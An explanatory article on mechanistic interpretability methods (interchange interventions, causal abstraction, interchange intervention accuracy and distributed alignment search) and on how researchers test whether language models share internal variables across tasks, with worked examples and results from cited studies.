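# Testing whether a language model uses the same internal variable in different tasks: interchange interventions and causal abstraction

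## Mediators, interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every possible next word. A single network can answer questions about geography, arithmetic and grammar, but we cannot tell from the answers alone how much computation the different questions share. The network might work out a fact once, hold it in an internal variable, and use that variable for many kinds of answer, or it might compute what it needs separately for each question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, test for shared variables by copying part of the network's internal state from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes as it should if that part holds the variable.

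### The transformer, briefly

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3, for instance, had 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the now common picture of this process. Each token position has a *residual stream*, a running vector from which every layer takes its input and to which every layer adds its output. Within a layer, *attention heads* move information from one token's stream to another's, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, layer $\ell$ computes

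$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their part. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

An *activation* is any vector that the network computes, such as the residual stream at layer 15 above the fourth word. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through the stream, so an experimenter who overwrites it at some point controls what all later computation receives from that point. The stream also has no preferred axes, so a variable need not sit in a single entry and can lie along any direction or in a subspace that several directions span.

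### One variable or separate computations

Suppose a user gives a model the story "Ana lives with her brother. Her brother lives in Lisbon" and asks which language people speak where Ana lives. In a separate run, the user gives it the same story and asks which continent she lives on. The model answers "Portuguese" and "Europe".

In one possible network, the two sentences produce a state that represents Ana's city, and the network computes either answer from that state. In another, the two computations share no representation of the city. Some attention heads collect the information needed for the language question from the text, which leads to "Portuguese", while other heads and layers do the corresponding work for the continent question, which leads to "Europe". Both networks make the correct predictions that training rewards. Mixtures are also possible, such as a shared city variable together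 with a shortcut used only for the language question.

These networks give the same answers for every city, so no list of questions and answers can tell them apart. They would respond differently if someone changed the city inside the network from Lisbon to Cairo. With a common variable, one change turns "Portuguese" into "Arabic" and "Europe" into "Africa". If the computations are separate, changing the city on the path to the language answer doesn't affect the continent answer, which stays "Europe".

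### Mediators and interchange interventions

A *mediator* is an internal state through which the input affects the output. The notion comes from causal mediation analysis, which Judea Pearl illustrated in 2001 with a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, so the aspirin mediates part of the drug's effect on their health. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

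The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists neurons, heads, full layer outputs, and subspaces that do not line up with individual neurons as candidate mediators. The usual measure of a mediator's importance is its *indirect effect*, which is the difference in some output quantity, such as the probability of "Portuguese", between a normal run and a run in which the experimenter has set the mediator to another value.

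An *interchange intervention* takes that other value from a second run of the same network on a different input. The *source run* is the forward pass that supplies the activation, and the *base run* is the one that receives it. In Ana's example, the base input could be the Lisbon story with the language question, and the source input could be the same text with Cairo in place of Lisbon. The experimenter picks a site, such as the residual stream at layer 15 above the last token of the story, and proceeds as follows.

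1. Run the network on the source input and save the vector at the site.
2. Run the network on the base input up to layer 15.
3. Overwrite the base run's vector at the site with the saved one, and leave the vectors at all other positions alone.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read off the answer.

If the answer is now "Arabic", the site carries information that determines the language. If it is still "Portuguese", either the site does not carry that information or the answer also reaches the output by another route. An answer such as "French" suggests that the swap disrupted the computation without transferring a usable value.

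In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) write an interchange intervention as $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$, which is the output of model $M$ on base input $b$ when the variables $V$ take the values they would have on source input $s$. Many papers call this "activation patching", but some researchers also use that term for setting activations to zero or adding a fixed vector to them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose using "activation patching" for any intervention on a hidden vector and "interchange intervention" only for the operation defined above.

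### High-level models

An answer of "Arabic" shows that the copied vector affects the output, but not what the vector represents, which might be the city or the language itself. The size of the effect does not settle this. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a small network that adds four numbers. On the input 3, 4, 5, 2, one hidden unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. A standard attribution method gives both units a score of 7, although they represent sums of different inputs.

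Researchers identify a variable by predicting *which* answer an intervention will produce. The prediction comes from a *high-level model*, a small causal model with named variables that a researcher proposes as a description of what the network computes. The main example of Geiger and colleagues is a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. Their high-level model first computes an intermediate sum $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, so it outputs 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3). On the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ equals 9. Using this value of $S$ while keeping the base value $z = 3$ changes the high-level model's output to 12. This is its *counterfactual output*, which can be calculated without running the network.

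The researcher then performs the matching intervention on the network at the location where $S$ is supposed to be. An output of 12 agrees with the hypothesis. An output of 6 means that the swap had no effect. An output of 15, which is the source's own answer, means that the location carried the whole sum rather than part of it.

One pair of inputs is weak evidence, however, because different hypotheses can predict the same output. If the location held $y + z$ instead of $x + y$, the intervention would add the source's 5 + 6 to the base's 1, which also makes 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) would distinguish the two hypotheses, since the output should be 12 if the location holds $x + y$ and 13 if it holds $y + z$.

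*Causal abstraction* is the relation that holds when the two models agree on all such tests. Let $H$ be the high-level model, $L$ the network, $V$ a high-level variable and $\Pi(V)$ the part of the network that the researcher pairs with it. Let $\kappa$ translate network outputs into high-level ones, for instance by picking the highest-scoring answer. For a high-level model with one intermediate variable, causal abstraction requires that, for every base input $b$ and source input $s$,

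$$\mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big).$$

When there are several intermediate variables, each needs its own location and has to pass its own tests. The claim is always relative to the pairing $\Pi$, because the same network can satisfy the equation for one choice of location and violate it for another.

In the Ana example, one high-level model computes both the language answer and the continent answer from a variable *City*. A rival model computes a *Language* variable and a *Continent* variable from the story, with no shared intermediate variable. If both runs ask about language, both models predict "Arabic", so even a perfect result would not distinguish them. Only interventions that involve both questions can, so researchers also score interventions across tasks.

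### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks almost never satisfy the equation for every pair of inputs, so researchers report how often it holds. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\Big[\kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big) = \mathrm{IntInv}(H, b, s, V)\Big].$$

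The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pairs tested. In principle the sum runs over all ordered pairs of inputs, but there are far too many to test, so researchers draw a random sample.

Suppose an experimenter runs ten interventions on Ana's city, all with the language question, and gets these (invented) results:

| City in base run | City in source run | Predicted answer | Network's answer |
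|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Cairo | Arabic | Arabic |
| Cairo | Lisbon | Portuguese | Portuguese |
| Lisbon | Tokyo | Japanese | Japanese |
| Tokyo | Rome | Italian | Italian |
| Rome | Athens | Greek | Greek |
| Athens | Lisbon | Portuguese | Portuguese |
| Athens | Cairo | Arabic | Greek |
| Rome | Tokyo | Japanese | Chinese |
| Lisbon | São Paulo | Portuguese | Portuguese |
| Cairo | Amman | Arabic | Arabic |

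Eight of the ten answers match, so the IIA is 0.8. IIA counts the two misses equally, even though the swap left the base answer unchanged for Athens and Cairo but changed it to a wrong answer for Rome and Tokyo.

The network would pass the last two rows even if the site did nothing. Lisbon and São Paulo share a language, as do Cairo and Amman, so the prediction equals the base run's original answer. Without those rows, the score is 6 out of 8, or 0.75. In their experiments on BERT, an early transformer language model, Geiger and colleagues computed success rates only on interventions with a change in the output label.

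A network can also answer every ordinary question correctly and still score below 100% on IIA. *Inducing Causal Structure* gives the example of a small network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. Its first hidden unit holds 0.45p + 0.05q, its second holds 0.05p + 0.5q, and the output is "true" when their sum is greater than 1. The network gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. The proposed high-level model pairs the first unit with p and the second with q.

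One intervention copies the first unit's value from a source input with p and q both true into the run on a base input with p false and q true. The high-level model then has both true and predicts "true". In the network, the first unit contributes 0.5 and the second stays at 0.5, so the sum is exactly 1 and the output is "false". There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two units, which gives 32 interventions, and 6 of them fail in this way. The IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

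According to Geiger and colleagues, the higher the IIA, the more justified a researcher is in reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network. That seems right for comparing scores on the same test, but an IIA of 81.25% means little without a baseline. In this example, the high-level model predicts "false" in 24 of the 32 cases, so a network that output "false" after every intervention would score 75%.

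A low score can also result from intervening on the wrong part of the representation. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a similar network that fails the test when it is applied unit by unit but passes perfectly after its hidden vector is rotated by 20 degrees. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns from data which directions to intervene on.

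### Why reading a variable out is not enough

An easier way to look for variables inside a network is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as Ana's city, from an activation. If the probe does well on new examples, the activation contains information about the city, but the network may not use that information to produce its answer.

Geiger and colleagues use a small network to show that a hidden unit can encode a value the network doesn't use. The network takes three numbers i, j and k, and its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output equals the second unit's value, and the other two units have no effect on it. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j without error. But when the input is (1, 2, 3), changing that unit's value from 3 to 9, the value it has on (4, 5, 6), leaves the output at 6. If the network computed its output by adding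 k to this unit's value, the output would have changed to 12.

Something similar, though less clear-cut, happens in full-size language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and removed selected groups. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily and that the model's output was also sensitive to flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the first two groups were closer, at about 12% and 8.5%. The probe's features therefore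 had some effect on the answer, but their weight in the probe was a poor guide to how much.

For Ana, this means that a probe finding "Lisbon" in the same place during both questions would not show that the two computations share a variable, because one or both might not use that information. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them. Such an intervention swaps the part of the activation that the probe reads between two inputs and checks whether the output changes to match.

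Probes can also miss representations that affect the output, so they can mislead even when used only to generate hypotheses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines how vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but those patches had no causal influence on the model's output. In the middle layers, the same patches did influence the output, but probes could recover the count from them only weakly. A researcher who intervened only where probes scored well would therefore have missed the causal role of the middle layers.

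## Distributed alignment search: learning which part of an activation carries a variable

### Why not single neurons

The network that fails unit by unit but passes after a 20-degree rotation is small enough to work through by hand. It too computes "p and q", and its two hidden units together hold the vector

$$h = p\,(0.94,\ 0.34) + q\,(-0.34,\ 0.94).$$

The network outputs "true" when the two entries add up to more than 1.8. Their sum is 1.88 when p and q are both true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is always correct.

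As in the earlier "p and q" network, copying the first unit from a source input with both true into a base input with only q true leaves the output "false". The copy changes h from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 0.94), whose components sum to 1.54. But p contributes to both units, so changing it from false to true increases the first by 0.94 and the second by 0.34. The copy made only the first change. Swapping the component of h along the direction (0.94, 0.34) makes both changes, and the output becomes "true".

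Geiger and colleagues, who built this example to introduce distributed alignment search (DAS), found the same thing in a network they had trained. Given four objects, the network was trained to output "true" if the first two matched and the last two matched, or if neither pair did, so both A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D count as "true". The high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair is equal. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 on its training pairs. A search over groups of neighbouring units reached 0.60, and the unit-by-unit arrangement closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Trying every group of units is not feasible. For groups of 32 out of the 768 units in one BERT vector, they estimated that it would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds, compared with 1,105 seconds for DAS.

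Neurons can still be a good unit inside an MLP, where each entry of the hidden vector passes through a nonlinear function on its own, which gives the individual axes a special role. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Keeping about 200 of these inner neurons and setting the rest to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct form. Doing the same with the MLP's outputs, which go into the residual stream, took about 100 times as many units. The argument for rotated subspaces is therefore strongest in the residual stream, where most DAS experiments on language models intervene.

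### Swapping one component of a vector

Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the vectors at the same site in the base run and the source run, each with $d$ entries. Let $P$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The intervention replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_b + P P^\top (h_s - h_b).$$

$P^\top$ measures how much the source differs from the base along each of the $k$ directions, and $P$ converts those $k$ numbers back into a change to the full vector. The part of the vector at right angles to these directions keeps its base value.

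In a two-dimensional example with one direction, the base activation is $b = (3, 1)$, the source activation is $s = (1, 5)$ and the direction is $a = (0.6, 0.8)$. The base's component along $a$ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the source's is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. The difference is 2, so the intervention adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to the base and produces (4.2, 2.6). The component along $a$ is now 4.6, as in the source, while the component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1.8.

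The first entry rose from 3 to 4.2, even though the source's first entry is only 1. Copying individual entries from the source could have produced only (1, 1), (3, 5) or (1, 5).

If the columns of $P$ are coordinate axes, the formula copies individual neurons, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as DAS with the identity transform. If $k = d$, it copies the whole vector, which is called *whole-state patching*. Geiger and colleagues describe the intervention as rotating both vectors, swapping some of the rotated coordinates and rotating back. The formula gives the same result, but a program needs to learn only the directions it swaps. For two directions in a 512-dimensional space, that is 1,024 numbers instead of the 262,144 in a full rotation matrix.

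### Learning the directions

Suppose a researcher wants to find Ana's city in a model that answers the language question. DAS then works as follows.

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of directions $k$, which is also called the *rank*.
2. Build pairs of base and source inputs, and use the high-level model to compute the counterfactual answer for each. A Lisbon base with a Cairo source gets "Arabic".
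3. Freeze all the weights of the network, and start with $k$ random directions at right angles.
4. For each pair, run both inputs, swap the component, let the later layers compute, and record the probability that the network gives to the counterfactual answer.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to raise that probability, keep them at unit length and at right angles, and repeat.
6. Fix the directions and compute the IIA on fresh pairs.

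The quantity that step 5 reduces is the cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_P\big(y^*_{b,s}\big),$$

where $y^*_{b,s}$ is the counterfactual answer and $p_P$ is the network's output distribution after the swap. IIA itself would not work as a training objective, because it changes only when an answer flips and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Cross-entropy changes smoothly. It is 2.3 for a pair where "Arabic" has probability 0.1, and falls to 0.1 when the probability reaches 0.9. Some researchers use other objectives, such as the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers.

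Unlike a probe, DAS fits directions whose exchange changes the output, and the gradient reaches them through the frozen later layers.

The variable DAS finds depends heavily on the pairs of base and source prompts it is trained on. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, proposes that a model answers a multiple-choice question by computing the position of the correct option and then looking up the letter at that position. Suppose the base prompt has options A, B, C, D with the second correct, and the source prompt has options P, Q, R, S with the third correct. Replacing the base's position with the source's should give "C", the base's third letter, while replacing its answer letter should give "R". If the source also used A to D, both swaps would give "C", and DAS could learn either variable.

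A subspace can also carry information besides the variable. To detect this, researchers include pairs of inputs where the variable has the same value but other things differ, so swapping the subspace should not change the answer. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) score these pairs separately from the ones where the variable changes. They also use three disjoint sets of pairs, the first to fit the directions, the second to choose among layers and ranks, and the third to compute the final score. Without the second set, a researcher who tries hundreds of combinations and reports the best one would overstate how well it works.

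Even a perfect IIA can leave it unclear which variable the subspace holds. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Their high-level variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal", and DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. They then ran DAS again inside the learned subspace to look for the identity of one of the words, and reached 0.98. The subspace therefore held the identities of the two words, from which the relation can be worked out, rather than the relation alone. The same check on the network that compared pairs of objects gave an IIA of about 0.5, which is chance, so that subspace did seem to hold equality itself.

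### Choosing the layer, the position and the rank

Researchers usually choose the token position by guessing where the variable should be, often with whole-state patching as a quick first scan. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), for example, first finds the position where copying the full vector most affects whether a model treats a phrase as metaphorical, then trains DAS there at the layer with the best IIA. Other researchers train a separate subspace at every layer and position. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of syntax, does this, repeating each run from five random starts and also training a control on flipped labels. Mueller and colleagues use every layer but only a few hand-picked positions. Some of those positions vary between inputs, since the token of the correct option comes later in a longer question.

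The search's result depends on the layer, because a network may represent a variable in only some of its layers. In the smallest network that Geiger and colleagues trained to compare pairs of objects, the best IIA for the two equality variables was 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third. The later layers have probably already combined the two variables into an answer.

If the rank (the number of directions) is too low, the swap transfers only part of the variable, and if it is too high, the swap also transfers other information. In the same network, the first-layer IIA rose from 0.88 at the smallest subspace size to 1.00 at the largest. One direction can be enough for a yes-or-no variable. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses a single direction for whether a sentence contains a "filler", a phrase such as "what" that belongs to a gap later in the sentence. Ana's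 city probably needs more directions because it has many possible values.

Trying all the combinations is slow. On MIB's multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, a full DAS search took Chang and colleagues about 510 minutes. Their own method first swaps whole layer vectors and records how the output probabilities change. It then matches those changes to the ones the high-level variables predict, and trains DAS only in the best-matching layers. This took 25 minutes and gave an average IIA of 0.875, compared with 0.896 for the full search.

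Their results also suggest caution in interpreting the selected rank. In one run, the full search located the answer letter in 512 dimensions at layer 20, while the shorter search located it in 128 dimensions at layer 24. Averaged over five runs, both searches scored 0.87 on that variable. A search selects one layer and rank where the swap works, but there may be others.

### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca study

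Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed the search over ranks by learning the size of the subspace along with its directions. Their method, Boundless DAS, learns a full rotation and gives each variable a block of the rotated coordinates, with adjustable boundaries $l$ and $r$. Coordinate $i$ gets a weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-l}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{r-i}{\beta}\right),$$

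where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. After the intervention, the coordinate is $m_i$ times its source value plus $1 - m_i$ times its base value.

The temperature $\beta$ starts high and falls during training. With boundaries at 0 and 100 and $\beta = 50$, coordinate 90 has weight 0.47 and coordinate 110 has weight 0.41, so moving a boundary changes the result slightly and gradient descent can adjust the boundary. At $\beta = 1$, these weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. For the final evaluation, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1, so the intervention becomes an ordinary subspace swap. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) uses a variant that drops the contiguous blocks and learns to assign each rotated coordinate to one of several variables or to none.

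Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item costs between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate variable or variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
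|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The random rotation provides a baseline, the *random-subspace floor*, which is the score from swapping a random subspace of the same size. The first two models score 36 to 40 points above this floor, and the other two only 10 to 12. In successful runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the 4,096-dimensional space.

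The researchers then tested whether the alignment would still hold when the prompt changed. They trained it with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then applied the same rotation to prompts with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 with the original bounds and 0.95 with the new ones. For the two-variable model, they inserted 20 unrelated passages before the instruction, and the best IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83. It was also 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

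These figures are maxima over all layers and positions, so they could hide a shift in the variable's location. The researchers therefore also correlated the IIA scores across locations before and after each change. The correlation was 0.99 with the inserted passages, which makes a large shift unlikely. For "True" and "False" it was 0.87, and it rose to 0.92 when they excluded the top three layers at the last token, where one would expect the network to be preparing the answer word.

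A control experiment shows why these tests were worth running. Wu and colleagues also trained Boundless DAS on a network of similar design with random weights, which could not do the task. Some subspaces still reached an IIA of 69%, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer, but the score fell to 0% on every changed prompt. The Alpaca alignment held up on all of them. However, all of these prompts involve the same comparison of a price with two bounds, so the results are evidence of a stable variable within one task but don't show whether other tasks use it.

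### How DAS compares with other methods

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives. One is whole-state patching. The other three start from ready-made features and learn only a mask that selects which ones to swap. The first uses single units, the second uses principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the third uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer. The continent column comes from RAVEL, a dataset of questions about cities, and the carry column comes from two-digit addition.

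| Method | Position of correct option | Answer letter | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 / 91 | 94 / 100 | 75 / 83 | 54 / 65 |
| Mask over units | 66 / 73 | 86 / 100 | 68 / 80 | 47 / 58 |
| Mask over principal components | 53 / 74 | 65 / 99 | 62 / 74 | 37 / 56 |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 / 65 | 80 / 99 | 64 / 72 | 38 / 55 |
| Whole state | 46 / 68 | 77 / 100 | 53 / 62 | 35 / 45 |

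At the best layer, the methods differ little on the answer letter, since even copying the whole state gives 100%. They differ much more on the position of the correct option, because a method has to change the position without also changing the letter. DAS leads there by 17 points. It has an advantage by design, as it is the only one of the five methods that fits its directions to the high-level model. Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a reference for methods that lack this supervision.

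DAS does not always score highest, however. On an easy science quiz with Gemma-2-2B, it reached 94% for the answer letter, while the mask over units reached 99%. Chang and colleagues later found that, on the multiple-choice task with the same model, DAS had the best average over the two variables but a mask over principal components scored higher on the answer letter (0.94 against 0.87).

Newer methods improve on some of these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two nonlinear extensions of DAS. The simpler one raised the best-layer score on Llama-3.1 from 83 to 89% for a city's continent, from 64 to 79% for its country and from 70 to 79% for its language. But Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough nonlinear map may itself compute the variable instead of finding it in the network. *From Directions to Regions* (2026)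 derives features from the local geometry of activations without labels, then selects among them with a mask. These features scored 3 to 16 points higher on RAVEL than principal components and autoencoder features, and higher than the mask over units in five of six cases.

The carried 1 has been harder to find. Mueller and colleagues judged the Gemma-2 results to be at chance and saw only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1, and the simpler nonlinear extension did no better than plain DAS, at 65%. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports an even clearer failure on four-digit problems, using two versions of a model from different stages of post-training. Boundless DAS selected slightly more than half of the 4,096 dimensions in each version, yet the swap produced the exact counterfactual answer for only 1 of the 64 held-out pairs (1.6%)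 in one version and 8 (12.5%) in the other. Scores on the 256 tuning pairs were just as poor, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the small test set does not explain the failure. Mueller and colleagues suggest that their own weak results may mean that the models have no carry variable, or that they represent it in a nonlinear way that a swap of linear subspaces cannot isolate.

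## Four meanings of "shared across tasks", and the test for each

The DAS scores so far come from subspaces trained and tested on the same task. Researchers who add a second task often say the two tasks "share" a mechanism or a representation, which can mean at least four different things, each with its own experiment. In the table, the training task is the language question about Ana and the test task is the continent question.

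| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared components | Find the attention heads and MLPs that matter for the language question, then disable or alter them during the continent question | The continent answer gets worse, or changes in a predictable way |
| Shared code | Learn a subspace on the language question, then swap it between two runs that both ask the continent question | With a Cairo source, "Europe" becomes "Africa" |
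| Portable value | Copy the city from a run with the language question into a run with the continent question | With a Cairo source, "Europe" becomes "Africa" |
| Common stored state | Change the city once in the model's state for the story, then ask both questions of that edited state | "Portuguese" becomes "Arabic" and "Europe" becomes "Africa" |

### Shared components

A *circuit* is the set of heads and MLPs that produce a behaviour. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019 with 384 attention heads. In one task, the model completes a short text in which Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert then gives a ring to someone. The answer is "Matthew", the name that appears only once. In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects and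 the model has to give the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

They looked for the important heads with *path patching*, a form of interchange intervention that lets the copied activation affect only chosen later components. Of the 32 heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. Two random sets of the same sizes would have about two heads in common. The shared heads included some that detect a repeated word and "mover heads" that copy a word to the output. The tasks differed in how the mover heads select the right word. In the name task, three "inhibition heads" shift the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name, and a "negative mover head" lowers that name's score directly. In the colour task, three other heads pass them information about which object the question refers to.

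GPT2-Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active in this task too, but attended to right and wrong colours alike. When they forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new errors. Intervening on the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and on the negative mover head alone to 78.1%. The mover heads, which they had not altered, now attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as their role in the name task would predict.

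This is better evidence than the head count because it shows that the heads also interact in the same way. But the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong, so the repair shows that the pathway works in both tasks but doesn't show that the model computes the same variable in both.

The number of shared heads is also hard to interpret. In GPT2-Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for the two tasks. In the larger GPT2-XL none were, although several of the XL heads for the name task behaved as mover heads in both tasks, so different heads can do the same job. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes a similar case, in which searches on different tasks returned different sets of heads, but the sets had a common part that worked across tasks.

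High overlap can mislead too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more than disabling another task's circuit did, by an average of 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. With the first method, the circuits of two different tasks had 56% of their components in common, mostly MLPs that seem to matter for almost everything. An overlap of 78% therefore needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks, as well as with random sets. Merullo and colleagues did compare unrelated tasks, and found that a circuit for comparing years had 17 to 22% of its components in common with the two main circuits, and one for recalling capital cities had 25%.

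Even heads that matter only for two particular tasks may just prepare the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its comparison, where both tasks end in "yes" or "no". The shared heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might only process the yes-or-no answer.

### Shared code

Suppose one attention head brings information about Ana's city to the last token of the prompt, whichever question the user asks. During the language question it writes the city along a direction $u$, and during the continent question along a direction $v$ at right angles to $u$. Disabling the head ruins both answers, so the two tasks share a component. But a subspace learned on the language question contains only $u$, so swapping it doesn't change the continent answer. This case is plausible because *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain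 Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used in different tasks often produces different outputs for each.

To test for a shared code, an experimenter learns a subspace $P_A$ on training task $A$, fixes it, and swaps it between runs that both come from test task $B$. *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap*, an entry in an online guide to testing interpretability claims, defines the resulting score, *cross-task IIA*. In the notation used above, it is

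$$\mathrm{IIA}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)\,\in\, B} \mathbf{1}\Big[\kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(L, b, s, P_A)\big) = \mathrm{IntInv}(H_B, b, s, V)\Big],$$

where $H_B$ is the high-level model of the test task. Only the directions come from task $A$. All activations and all predicted answers come from task $B$.

The score can be low even when the two tasks represent a variable in similar ways. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, adds and subtracts. They trained a separate 22-dimensional subspace for each combination of operation and format. When they used a subspace learned on one format to intervene on the same operation in the other format, they recovered 53% of the effect of using the other format's own subspace. The figure rose to 91% when they first fitted a rotation and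 a single scale factor between the two subspaces, while random rotations failed. The model seems to arrange numbers in much the same pattern for text and images, but along partly different directions. This is a weaker finding than a shared code, because fitting the rotation requires data from the test task.

### Portable value

In a shared-code test, the high-level model of the test task is enough to predict the answer. If the source run comes from another task, the prediction depends on both high-level models. Let $f_A$ be the step that computes the variable in task $A$, and let $g_B$ be the step that turns it into an answer in task $B$, together with whatever else in the base prompt matters, $r(b)$. The counterfactual answer is then

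$$y^* = g_B\big(f_A(s),\, r(b)\big).$$

For this to be defined, both high-level models must contain the variable, its values must be of the same kind in both (or come with a rule for translating them), and $g_B$ must accept the source's value. The final steps can differ. In the Ana example, $f_A$ reads the city from the story and $g_B$ looks up its continent, so the continent question can use the value "Cairo" from a language question.

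*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts such as "6+8=" and "What month is six months after August?". Its high-level model turns August into 8 and adds six to get 14. For a months question, it subtracts 12 and outputs the second month, February, while for plain addition it outputs 14. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into any months question should therefore produce "February". At layer 18, this intervention gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it did so about as often as Llama answers ordinary questions correctly.

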